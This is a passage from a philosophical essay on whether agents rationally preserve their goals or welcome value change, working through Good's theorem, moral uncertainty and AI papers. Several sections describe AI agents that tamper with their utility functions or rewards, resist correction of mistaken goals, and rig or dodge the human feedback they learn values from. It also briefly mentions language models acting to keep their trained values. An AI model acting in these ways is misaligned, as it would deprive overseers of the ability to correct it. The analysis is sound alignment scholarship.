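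Each step gets a utility between 0 and 1. The agent gives later steps less weight by multiplying the utility of each successive step by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, for example, the total cannot be more than 10.

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, which depends on whether it makes legal moves and wins. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

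The agent's choice depends on how it evaluates its options. A *hedonistic* agent, which uses moving scoring, types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, no policy scores higher than always choosing the constant utility function, which earns the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) whatever happens on the board. They add that an equivalent result holds if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its later behaviour. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop.

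An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would still choose them. It therefore expects the same total utility whether or not it modifies itself. The second theorem shows that it is indifferent between the two, so it might damage its own program.

A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it knows that any new policy it adopts will choose its later actions. It sees that with the constant utility function it would stop trying to win, which is worse by its present utility function, so it does not type the command.

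The theorem about realistic agents is the formal version of the goal-preservation argument. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far by its original utility function, and is considering a new policy that would make a worse choice after at least one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, adopting this policy would lower its expected total utility, so an agent that chooses optimally keeps its original policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

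The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster. Its new policy might even contain bad instructions for situations it will never reach. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent would not choose to change its utility function, but the proof assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues show without this assumption that the agent never makes a change that leads it to act worse by its original standard, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

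Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility functions, since they are defined as pursuing those functions. The theorem shows what follows if an agent judges the future by its present values and understands how it might change, but not whether any particular person or machine is like that.

The theorem also leaves out the exceptions that Bostrom describes. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody can offer it a better bargain after seeing its goals. They also assume that its utility does not depend on its modifications, so it cannot have preferences about its own goals, and that storing goals uses no resources. These simplifications are reasonable for a proof, but because of them the theorem does not apply to Ana's decision about the donor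 or to a couple's decision to have a child.

The realistic agent also has faults. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. A realistic agent designed to update its utility function as it learns what its designers want will want to modify itself to stop learning, because learning would change the utility function it started with. Even if the agent keeps its utility function, it might tamper with the chess program to receive high rewards without winning.

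### Marian's wall

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends based on reasons). Since Omohundro and Bostrom want to predict how agents with almost any final goal will behave, they can rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

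Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She works towards the goal on the first day, and by the second day, when she does nothing towards it, she no longer has it. There seems to be no time at which she has the goal and fails at it. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem.

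The obvious reply is that Marian is wrong not to press the button. When she decides, she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it will not be blue unless she presses the button. Pressing it is as necessary as having enough paint, and throwing away the paint would certainly be irrational.

Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is not like other means. If Marian throws away the paint, she will wake up wanting a blue wall but unable to finish it. If she lets the goal lapse, the wall will stay unfinished, but finishing it will no longer be her goal. They therefore think means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a current goal, as long as it will no longer have that goal when it fails.

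This answer wrongly equates irrationality with failing to achieve one's goals. People can fail through bad luck without being irrational. And suppose Marian throws away the paint while she still wants to finish the wall, then dies unexpectedly in the night. Throwing away the paint was irrational even though she never lived to fail at her goal. It was irrational because she did not take a means that she knew was necessary to something she wanted at the time. The same is true when she leaves the button alone.

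Southan and colleagues have a better case if Marian drops the goal at once. Many philosophers think rationality forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending to take that means. A person can avoid this combination by giving up the end. If Marian decides on the first afternoon that she does not care what colour the wall is, and puts down her brush, her intentions are consistent both before and after she changes her mind. They become inconsistent if she still wants a blue wall but decides not to press the button.

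Means-rationality may well permit an agent to drop a final goal outright, but it gives the agent no motive to do so. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. An agent that always chooses what would best serve its present goal will not usually drop that goal, even if dropping it would not be irrational. The timing problem therefore weakens the claim that agents must keep their goals more than it weakens the prediction that agents of this kind will tend to keep them.

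The dispute also depends on what sort of goal an agent has. Someone who wants cake tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like it then. If she loses her appetite overnight, she has no reason to regret missing the cake, and she had no reason to protect her appetite beforehand. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such desires as conditional on their own persistence. Gandhi's desire is different, because he wants people to live whether or not he goes on wanting it. Ana's concern for equality is probably like Gandhi's, since she wants the gap to be narrower in ten years whether or not she still cares about it.

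### How many agents have this reason

Bostrom argues more broadly that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and preserving their final goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests this thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we pick at random from all possible desires. Sia's desires assign a number to every way the world might go. Before we learn what Sia desires, we have no reason to expect one world to satisfy those desires better than another.

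An agent can best satisfy some of these desires by letting them change. Suppose Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one will make her want only to press the left one again. Sia should press the left button at once, even though this changes her goal, because protecting her goal would mean never pressing the button.

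In other decisions, an agent with random desires does tend to favour keeping them. In Gallow's main example, Sia can keep her desires or change them, and will then choose between two prizes, A and B. She will choose A if she changes her desires, and whichever prize she prefers now if she keeps them.

If she cares only about which prize she gets, she is equally likely to prefer A or B. If she prefers A, she does not mind whether her desires change. If she prefers B, she wants to keep them. So keeping her desires is never worse and is sometimes better.

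Gallow also considers the case where Sia cares about the change itself. She might, for instance, prefer getting A as a changed agent to getting A as she is. She then has three outcomes to compare: A with new desires, A with her present desires, and B with her present desires. She gets the first if she changes, and whichever of the other two she prefers if she doesn't. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If we draw her scores for the three outcomes independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

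Sia benefits from keeping her desires because her later self will then choose as she would now. Gallow expects this to make desire preservation more likely in many other decisions, and considers it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But a two-in-three chance is far from certainty, and Gallow does not claim that the tendency would outweigh everything else that matters in a more realistic decision. Actual agents also don't get their desires at random, so to predict what one will do, we need to know what it wants and how it makes decisions.

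Omohundro thinks that powerful agents will have a reason to remove their own irrationalities, so we already know something about how they will make decisions. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money without ever being better off by her own standards. An agent that wanted to avoid such losses would try to make its preferences consistent and behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

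Bostrom is less sure that this pressure applies so generally. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, may lose little by having some incoherent beliefs, and correcting them may use more resources than leaving them alone. Consistency also wouldn't be enough to make an agent preserve its goals. The hedonistic chess player maximises an expected total too, but it gives up its original goal at the first opportunity.

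Researchers have found some language models acting to keep the values they acquired in training, though a commenter on *Why Corrigibility Is Hard and Important (IABIED Resources)* thinks later work fits the prediction less well.

The goal-preservation argument therefore gives agents a defeasible reason to resist changes to their goals if they judge the future by their present goals, want those goals achieved whether or not they will still have them, and understand how a change would affect what they do. Gandhi meets these conditions, at least where killing is concerned. Many people meet them for a few things they care about and are relaxed about the rest. A man who loves jazz, for example, may be happy to think that he will prefer opera when he is seventy.

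### Goals that depend on how one sees the world

The formulas also assume that an agent's present values give a definite score to every future state of the world. Wolfhart Totschnig challenged this picture of goals in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He argued that the usual case for thinking a rational agent would not change its final goal depends on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better.

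Learning can remove an agent's instrumental reason to preserve a goal. For example, a missionary whose only final goal is to save souls might read books that make him certain there are no souls. Every option would then serve his goal equally well, since none would save any. He would no longer have an instrumental reason to preserve the goal, and if he replaced it with a desire to relieve suffering, he would give up nothing he could have achieved. But while he still believed in souls, he might have had a strong instrumental reason to avoid those books, because he thought souls would be lost if he stopped preaching.

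More often, a new understanding of the world leaves a goal with several possible meanings. Bostrom allows that an agent whose basic understanding of the world changes might have to translate its goal into new terms. A defender of goal preservation can say that a good translation keeps the goal rather than replacing it. This answer works well when there is one obvious translation, but the old goal may not determine which translation is best.

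Bostrom also suggests that people are often happy to let their values drift because they do not know exactly what those values are. Ana, for example, has always measured inequality by income, but she may start to wonder whether she minded differences in income or in standing all along. Her wish to preserve her concern for equality does not help her decide, because she does not yet know which choice would preserve it.

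## Whether wanting whatever is right escapes the argument

Ben can ask which kinds of inequality, if any, it is right to reduce, and he keeps his final goal whatever the answer is. He therefore doesn't share Ana's difficulty over what to preserve, and he seems to have no reason to resist moral arguments, even if the case for goal preservation is sound. A simple model shows when this is true.

### A model of Ben

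Suppose that Ben has not yet heard the argument against equality. He has credence 0.6 that equality matters in itself and credence 0.4 that only people's welfare matters. He chooses the act *a* with the highest value of:

Σₘ C(*m*) × V(*a*, *m*)

Here C(*m*) is his credence in the moral theory *m*, V(*a*, *m*) is how good the act *a* is if *m* is correct, and the sum covers all the theories he takes seriously.

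The charity can afford one of two plans. Plan A narrows the gap between the districts and is worth 10 if equality is right and 0 otherwise. Plan B raises welfare and is worth 12 if welfare alone is right and 0 otherwise. If Ben has to act today, plan A is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to him and plan B is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so he chooses plan A.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the two theories share a scale, so that a unit of value is the same amount on both. It is hard to say what would make that true. If we doubled the figure for welfare, plan B would be worth 9.6, and Ben would choose it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend this kind of calculation only when the theories' differences in value are comparable. For theories that only rank the options, they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points for every other option it beats.

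### Reflection and a pill

Now suppose Ben can reflect before he chooses and is sure to reach the truth. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that he will confirm that equality matters and choose plan A, worth 10, and a 0.4 chance that he will learn that only welfare matters and choose plan B, worth 12. Reflection is therefore worth 6 + 4.8 = 10.8 to him, compared with 6 for acting now.

Ana judges both plans by equality alone, so today plan A is worth 10 to her and plan B is worth nothing. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that reflection would change her mind and lead her to choose plan B. Reflection would therefore reduce her expected score from 10 to 6, so she refuses to reflect. Ben agrees with her about where reflection might lead, but unlike her, he sees a change of mind as a possible gain.

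Ben would still refuse some kinds of influence. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him believe in welfare whether or not it is the right view. If he took it, he would choose plan B, which is worth only 4.8 by his present credences, so he turns the pill down.

Two people who seem much like Ben would choose differently. Felix wants only to act on his own moral beliefs, whatever they are. The pill appeals to him because it would make him certain that plan B was right, and he would then carry it out. Dora cares directly about both equality and welfare, in a six-to-four ratio, and has no view about which is right. Her calculation today looks exactly like Ben's. But if reflection might leave her caring about only one of them, she judges the result by her current mixture, by which plan A is worth 6 and plan B 4.8. Reflection is then worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 5.52 to her, so she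 would rather act at once.

| Person | Act now | Reflect perfectly | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Dora | 6 | 5.52 | 4.8 |
| Felix | 6 | 10.8 | 12 |

Ben is the only one of the four who accepts reflection and refuses the pill. He differs from Dora because his 0.6 is his confidence that a moral view is true, while hers is how much she cares about something. He differs from Felix because he wants to do what is right, and the pill cannot change what is right.

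### Advice that Ben must follow

Nobody reflects perfectly, so suppose that Ben can commit to acting on the verdict of a process that is right with probability *r*, whichever theory is true. The process might be a committee he promises to obey, or a retreat that he knows will leave him convinced of one view or the other. Committing is worth 10.8 × *r* to him. He accepts only if this is more than 6, so *r* must exceed about 0.56. Tossing a coin would be worth 5.4, so he would do better to act on his present opinion.

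He has much less to fear if he may hear the verdict and then make up his own mind. Suppose the process is right 80% of the time. We can split the expected value of each plan according to which verdict Ben hears:

| Plan | Verdict for equality | Verdict for welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| B | 0.96 | 3.84 | 4.8 |

If Ben acts now, he has to choose a whole row, and the better row gives him 6. If he waits, he can choose the better plan in each column, which gives him 4.8 + 3.84 = 8.64. Waiting cannot make him worse off on average, because he can still choose plan A in both columns, as he would have done without waiting. He can even learn from an adviser who is right only 20% of the time, if he knows this, because he can do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. A coin toss would be useless, but he could ignore it.

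The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. If an agent maximises expected utility and can make a free observation before choosing, then looking first is always at least as good, by the agent's own lights, as choosing straight away. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from cases where the observation turns out to be *k*. Good's proof uses the following inequality:

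Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side adds up the best entry in each column, and the right side is the best row total. They are equal only if one act is best no matter what the agent observes.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from A. J. Ayer. If one probability that a horse will win is correct given what we know about its jockey, and another is correct given much more information, why is it better to use the second when betting? Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

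Good's theorem also applies to Ana when the evidence concerns facts, so she should welcome a free study of which schemes narrow the gap. But the theorem assumes that the agent has the same utilities before and after the observation, and an argument against equality might change Ana's. Ben's utilities would stay the same, because V(*a*, *m*) already gives the value of each plan under each theory. He can therefore treat a moral argument as more evidence.

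### When free advice can look harmful

Ben may not have a credence as exact as 0.6, and may only be able to say that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, under the plausible existing rules for how such agents should choose.

Another difficulty arises if Ben is unsure how to make decisions. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) imagines Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or stake it on a fair coin toss. She gets a mug worth 96 if she wins and nothing if she loses. The gamble is worth 48 by ordinary expected utility, but only 24 by a rival theory that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Rita thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct, and an infallible oracle offers to tell her for free which one is.

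If Rita asks, she will then gamble if the oracle names the ordinary theory and keep the sticker if it names the cautious one. This plan scores 40 on the ordinary theory and 22 on the cautious theory, which is less than simply gambling scores on either. Averaging the two theories' scores gives 36 for gambling, 32 for keeping the sticker and 31 for asking. So a rule that averages moral or practical theories in this simple way can recommend refusing free and perfectly reliable advice, even though it seems obvious that she should ask.

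Russell's repair is to count a theory's score for an option only where that theory is correct, so the ordinary theory's rating of Rita's cautious choice doesn't count in a world where the ordinary theory is false. On this method, asking is worth 40 and is her best option. Ben's 10.8 already uses the repaired method, since it counts plan A only where equality is right and plan B only where welfare is. With the simple average, reflection would be worth 5.52 to him, and he would refuse it, as Dora does.

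Russell proves that this repair has a surprising drawback. If Rita always welcomes free information about which theory is correct, and thinks that caution might be rational, she will sometimes have to avoid free information about ordinary facts. Rico, in Russell's example, is also unsure which theory is correct, and he chooses between a certain 23 and a gamble on two coins. On the ordinary theory, the gamble is always worth 23. On the cautious theory, it is worth 22 beforehand, but 24 if he learns that the first coin landed heads and 32 if he learns that it landed tails. Before hearing anything, Rico prefers the certain 23. He would take the gamble whatever he heard about the first coin, so he would rather not hear. Ben can welcome all free evidence, moral and factual, only if he is sure that ordinary expected value is the right way to handle risk.

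### What Ben still protects

Suppose someone offers Ben a different pill that would replace his wish to do right with a love of opera. If he took it, he would carry out neither plan, which is worth 0 to him, so he refuses. The goal-preservation argument therefore applies to Ben after all. He has the same kind of reason to protect his final goal as Ana has to protect hers, but his goal is so general that he can keep it while changing his mind about equality. He also has a reason to protect whatever helps him find out what is right, such as his ability to reason and his contact with people who disagree with him.

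Ben would usually refuse to become like Ana, too. If a drug made him care directly and permanently about equality, he would choose plan A, which is worth 6, whatever he later learned. If he keeps his wish to do right, he can still reflect, which is worth 10.8. The wish is valuable to him partly because it lets him correct his mistakes.

This reason can also be defeated. The drug might make Ben so devoted that plan A would be worth 20 if equality is right. Taking it would then be worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, and he should accept. Or he might become convinced, as Zhang is, that nobody should care about rightness as such. His wish to do right would then give him a reason to try to get rid of that wish. This is not contradictory, just as it is not contradictory for a man who can't sleep to do best by no longer trying to.

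### Whose estimate of reliability

Ben uses his own estimate of *r*, which depends on what he already believes. Imagine a man who shares Ben's sincere wish to do whatever is right, but whose sect has taught him that outsiders argue well because they are skilled deceivers. He thinks that listening to outsiders would convince him of their view whether or not it was true, and he puts the chance that they are right at 0.3. Given these beliefs, he would be foolish to attend their meetings, so his wish to do right leads him to avoid the people who could correct him.

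He might avoid them even if nobody could force him to act on what they said. Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence does no harm, but only if the agent expects to respond to it well. A person often can't tell whether a good argument or a clever speaker has persuaded him. If Ben suspects that he will believe the last person he talks to, he is in much the same position as someone who has promised to obey, and he should listen only if he thinks the speaker is reliable enough.

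MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that people look at their own past and ask how many months they have spent thinking about ethics, how often they changed their view as a result, and how much the changes affected their decisions. Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes might instead be a sign of overconfidence, since someone who changes her mind every month may be reacting too strongly to each new argument. They accept that people probably do this often, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also make people change their moral views less than they should.

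### The effect of confidence

If Ben's credence in equality rises to 0.95, acting now is worth 9.5 to him and perfect reflection is worth 9.5 + 0.05 × 12 = 10.1, so the gain from reflecting falls from 4.8 to 0.6. If he must obey the verdict of a fallible process, he accepts only if it is right more than 94% of the time. Even if he can weigh the verdict for himself, a process that is right 90% of the time would never change his choice, so it is worth nothing to him.

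A colleague might well mistake this confident Ben for Ana, since neither of them spends an afternoon reconsidering equality. Suppose giving up the afternoon would lower Ben's score by 1. He would gladly have accepted that loss when his credence was 0.6, but he won't at 0.95. If somebody else starts the argument, he still has no reason to leave the room, but Ana does, because even a 0.05 chance of conversion would reduce her expected score from 10 to 9.5.

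Confidence matters less when a mistake would be very serious. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a foundation's leader has $10 million to give either to a malaria charity or to campaigns to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no moral value. But if it does, the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the malaria charity. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out for certain whether it does.

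She is more likely to have to rely on the majority opinion of philosophers. That opinion is worth about $2.3 million to her if she thinks it is right 90% of the time, and about $300,000 if she thinks it is right 75% of the time. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would support the malaria charity whatever the philosophers concluded. Like Ben, she can decide that moral inquiry is pointless merely because she has a low opinion of the people who do it.

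### Learners that steer what they learn

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses machines that choose by a formula very close to Ben's. Such a machine has a set of possible utility functions and weights each one by the probability that it is correct, meaning only that it meets a standard set by the machine's programmers, such as the answers people give to its questions. The machine learns its values while it works, so it already has some values when it decides what to ask. It could use these to steer which values it acquires, a danger Armstrong calls *motivated value selection*. For example, it might question people who are likely to give the answers it prefers, or wait until people are tired before asking them.

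Armstrong illustrates this with a puzzle named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, "Cake or Death". A machine gives equal credence to the view that baking cakes is good and the view that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmers which view is correct. If it judges its later actions by its present values, each cake and each death counts for 0.5. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so the machine doesn't ask.

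The machine has made Dora's mistake of treating a credence as the strength of a desire. If it scores each outcome by the values that are correct in that case, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks.

The machine can still go wrong in a subtler way. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will answer "cake", but its credences will not change until it hears them. Asking now will certainly lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The machine therefore prefers to stay officially undecided. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. People do something similar when they avoid a film about slaughterhouses because they expect it to convince them that eating meat is wrong. If they expect the film to convince them with good evidence, they should already have begun to change their minds.

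Armstrong's remedy is a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every utility function *u* and every action *a* open to the agent:

E[P(*u* is correct | *a*)] = P(*u* is correct)

The agent can expect its credences to change, but none of its actions can make it expect them to move in a particular direction. If it knows that the programmers will say "cake", it must already be sure that cake is right. Armstrong strengthens the condition so that it holds given any further fact, because otherwise the agent might avoid hearing, for example, that the right option is whichever one is harder. An agent that met the full condition would have no reason to avoid learning about its values when this required no sacrifice, but Armstrong does not know how to build one.

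The paper also offers a cruder solution. Whenever the programmers replace one utility function with another, they add a compensating amount, so that the machine neither gains nor loses by the change. It therefore pursues its old values fully until the change and its new values fully afterwards. But unlike Ben, who wants to learn, the machine is indifferent to learning, so it may not protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present standard.

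Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later worked out how far a learner can steer the process. Their main example is a child who is choosing between two careers and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child would score 10 with the goal of becoming a banker and only 1 with the goal of becoming a doctor. What the child can do depends on the parents:

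- If they always agree, asking either one simply reveals an answer that the child cannot affect. This kind of learning is *uninfluenceable*.
- If each of them is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't make one answer more likely. This kind of learning is *unriggable*, but the child's choice of parent can still change the answer.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a goal by picking a parent. This kind of learning is *riggable*.

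In the riggable case, the child asks the mother even if doing so loses 1 point whichever goal is right, because 9 points is still more than 1. The child accepts a loss by both goals to end up with the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, there is a way to relabel the goals that leads to this kind of waste.

They also trained agents on a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and go straight for the money. It expected to score 4.9 by its own undecided standard, but it scored −0.1 by the standard that either parent would have given it.

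Unriggable learning can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that its goal will be for its own side to lose. The agent is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process counts as unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

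To prevent such manipulation, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by something the agent cannot affect. For instance, designers could tell the agent to pursue whatever goal someone would have written down if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still forge a note, but the forgery would not be evidence of what its goal is. The disadvantage is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because if people can modify the process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly rig it.

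In these terms, Felix's learning is riggable and Ben's is uninfluenceable, at least if what is right doesn't depend on what Ben comes to believe. Ben can fool himself about which plan is right, but doing so gains him nothing by his own standard. The programmed machine is less secure, because if its "correct" values are simply whatever people tell it, it can change what is correct by changing what they say.

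### Reasoning about final goals

All these agents have a standard for correct values from the start. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that advanced machines may become ethical even if nobody gives them such a standard. Petersen starts from Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Programmers could not settle in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether staples do or whether clips too flimsy to hold any paper do, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. Petersen argues that "learning final goals is tantamount to reasoning about final goals", and that such reasoning could lead the machine to ethics.

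An obvious objection is that nobody can learn a final goal. If the machine revises its goal to meet some further standard, then meeting that standard was its final goal all along. If there is no further standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Ben can accept the first alternative, since his final goal was always to do right. For the machine, Petersen proposes overall coherence among its beliefs and possible goals as the standard. This is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

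Petersen is probably right about vague goals. When Ana wonders whether she minds differences in income or in standing, she is working out what her goal is, and making her concerns more coherent seems a sensible way to do that. But coherent goals are not necessarily good. As Petersen acknowledges, Allan Gibbard thought there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim was to maximise suffering.

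Petersen therefore adds an argument about personal identity. Machines that can copy themselves will find no sharp line between their future selves and other agents who carry on their goals. Looking back, they will also find none between their own goals and their designers', or between their designers' goals and everyone else's. A machine that looked for coherence among all these goals would be doing something very like ethical reasoning.

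The backward step is the weakest part of this argument. A machine could understand exactly what its designers wanted without wanting it. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, makes this point by comparing machines to people. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, but people who learn this don't spend all their time donating sperm or eggs. They would rather love a few children, and when they think about what sort of people to be, they use the preferences they already have.

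Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be highly ethical. He also grants that the argument may not apply to machines whose goals are simple enough to program directly.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory and AI, suggests more modestly that it may be impractical to build highly intelligent machines with fixed final goals. The machines people do build might be confused about their goals, as humans are, and have to work them out by something like philosophical reasoning. If so, they would often amend their goals. Wei Dai also doubts that the vague inclinations people call goals are strong or clear enough to make anyone think "I must keep this goal".

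Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of optimism with the goal-preservation argument. A machine that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will notice that this desire leads to such cheesecakes, and will see nothing to correct. They accept that decision theory can represent agents who are unsure of their own utilities, and that people sometimes change what they ultimately care about. For example, someone indifferent to the enslavement of strangers may come to think that it matters.

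Wei Dai's suggestion concerns agents without a definite goal, so the cheesecake machine, which has one, is not a counterexample. Confused agents will plausibly amend their goals, but it is less clear that the amendments will be improvements. Ben revises his views to get them right, but an agent without that wish might settle its confusion in whatever way came to mind first. Yudkowsky and Soares know several adults who trace their whole outlook to one thought they had on a particular day at about age six, and who are not sure they would have had it later that week.

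## How people who care about particular things can accept change

The Ana who refused to reflect cared only about the gap between the districts, and had no doubt about what counts as narrowing it. Real people usually care about more things, and their concerns are vaguer, so they may have reasons to accept new values even if they have no general wish to do whatever is right.

### Learning what one already cares about

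Many values leave questions open. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) describes a woman who takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann calls this *refinement*. In *replacement*, a new value takes the place of an old one. In *development*, a person adds a value without losing any, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too.

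Ammann argues that the woman has changed her values, rather than only found out what honesty meant to her all along, because she could have refined her idea of honesty differently. She might have decided that white lies are acceptable, or that it matters whether people tell the truth gladly or only from duty. Similarly, a child's early hatred of violence does not settle whether the child will become a pacifist or come to think that a strong state is the best protection against violence.

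Refinement is easy to accept, because a value that doesn't settle a question gives no reason to resist an answer. But it may not give a reason to look for one either. Suppose Ana's charity can pay for cash grants, which would reduce differences in income, or for mixed schools, which would reduce differences in standing. She does not know which kind of inequality she objects to. If she thinks there is a right answer, gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, and scores a plan at 10 if it reduces the kind that matters and 0 otherwise, then acting now is worth 5 to her and finding out first is worth 10. But perhaps she divides her concern equally between the two kinds, and expects reflection to leave her caring about only one. Then either plan is worth 5 by her present standard whether or not she reflects, so she neither loses nor gains by reflecting.

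So Ana has a positive reason to inquire only if she wants to reduce whatever kind of inequality is really objectionable. This desire is *de dicto* but local, because it concerns inequality and not rightness in general.

The same is true of someone who cares about justice and wants to learn what it requires. One such person might care about fair shares and fair hearings and call them "justice", while another might want to do whatever justice requires. If both became convinced that justice requires making wrongdoers suffer even when this helps nobody, the second would have a motive to punish. The first might say that justice was never quite what she cared about. Her concern is like the third kind of desire Howard describes, because she cares about certain features of acts, whatever they are called.

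A local *de dicto* desire, such as wanting to do whatever is just, is harder to condemn as a fetish. Even Weatherson accepts that people may care in a similar way about whether an act is cowardly. But such a desire prompts fewer questions, since it can move someone to ask what justice is but not whether mercy matters more.

Ammann argues more generally that values must be open to change. People do not start life with a complete picture of the world, so they meet situations that their values don't cover. Artificial wombs, for instance, could raise questions about parenthood that most people have never considered. Ammann concludes that a person can take a stance on something genuinely new only by changing her values.

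One reply is that only shallow values change, in the service of deeper ones that stay fixed. When Garry comes to love poetry, perhaps he has only found another source of pleasure. Ammann objects that we can always invent a deeper value after the fact, and that doing so explains nothing. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help us predict whether he will like jazz. Some critics insist that a person's real final values are, by definition, the ones she would not want to change. That would make goal preservation true by definition, but it would leave open whether anyone has such values.

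Ammann's argument gives good reason to think that people's values change, but not that people should always be glad when they do. Even an added value competes with the old ones. If Ana became absorbed in the ethics of artificial wombs, she would have fewer evenings for the charity.

### Caring about a person

Concern for a particular person is often open to change in a way that concern for a cause is not. Imagine a father who thinks that achievement is what makes a life go well, and who therefore wants his daughter to become a surgeon. He later comes to think that friendship and contentment matter more, and stops pushing her. He has given up an ambition that he held for years, but his concern for her has not changed, and it gave him a reason to think again. His wish has this form:

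- There is a person *x* such that he wants that: whatever is good for *x*, *x* has it.

A father who wants what is good for his daughter, whatever that turns out to be, cares about her in particular without tying his concern to a particular view of what is good for her. His concern is therefore *de re* about her and *de dicto* about what is good for her.

Nobody would call it a fetish for a father to want whatever is good for his daughter. If he cared only about a fixed list of things, such as piano lessons and good marks, he would seem to love her less. Zhang could still reply, as with healthy food, that rightness, unlike a daughter's good, is not worth caring about.

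The father also has to decide how far to trust his daughter's own view of what is good for her. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, accepts that parents and teachers may judge what is good for young children, but thinks it would be "both false and offensive" to claim to know better than her university students what a flourishing life would be for them. She might know more than they do about good lives in general, but she cannot work out the meaning of their lives for them. Someone who cares about another adult should therefore expect to learn what is good for that person from the person themselves.

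He cannot simply defer to what she wants, though. An animal activist may care more about animals than about her own happiness, so a friend who helps her succeed may leave her no better off.

This kind of openness doesn't extend to the question of who matters. The father's love for his daughter gives him a reason to listen to arguments about what makes her life go well, but not to an argument that he should spend her college fund on strangers' children. Ana also has little of this openness if she cares only about equality, because equality has no welfare for her to be mistaken about. If she cares about the poorest families too, she has a reason to ask whether having enough would help them more than a narrower gap would.

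### Wanting to be open

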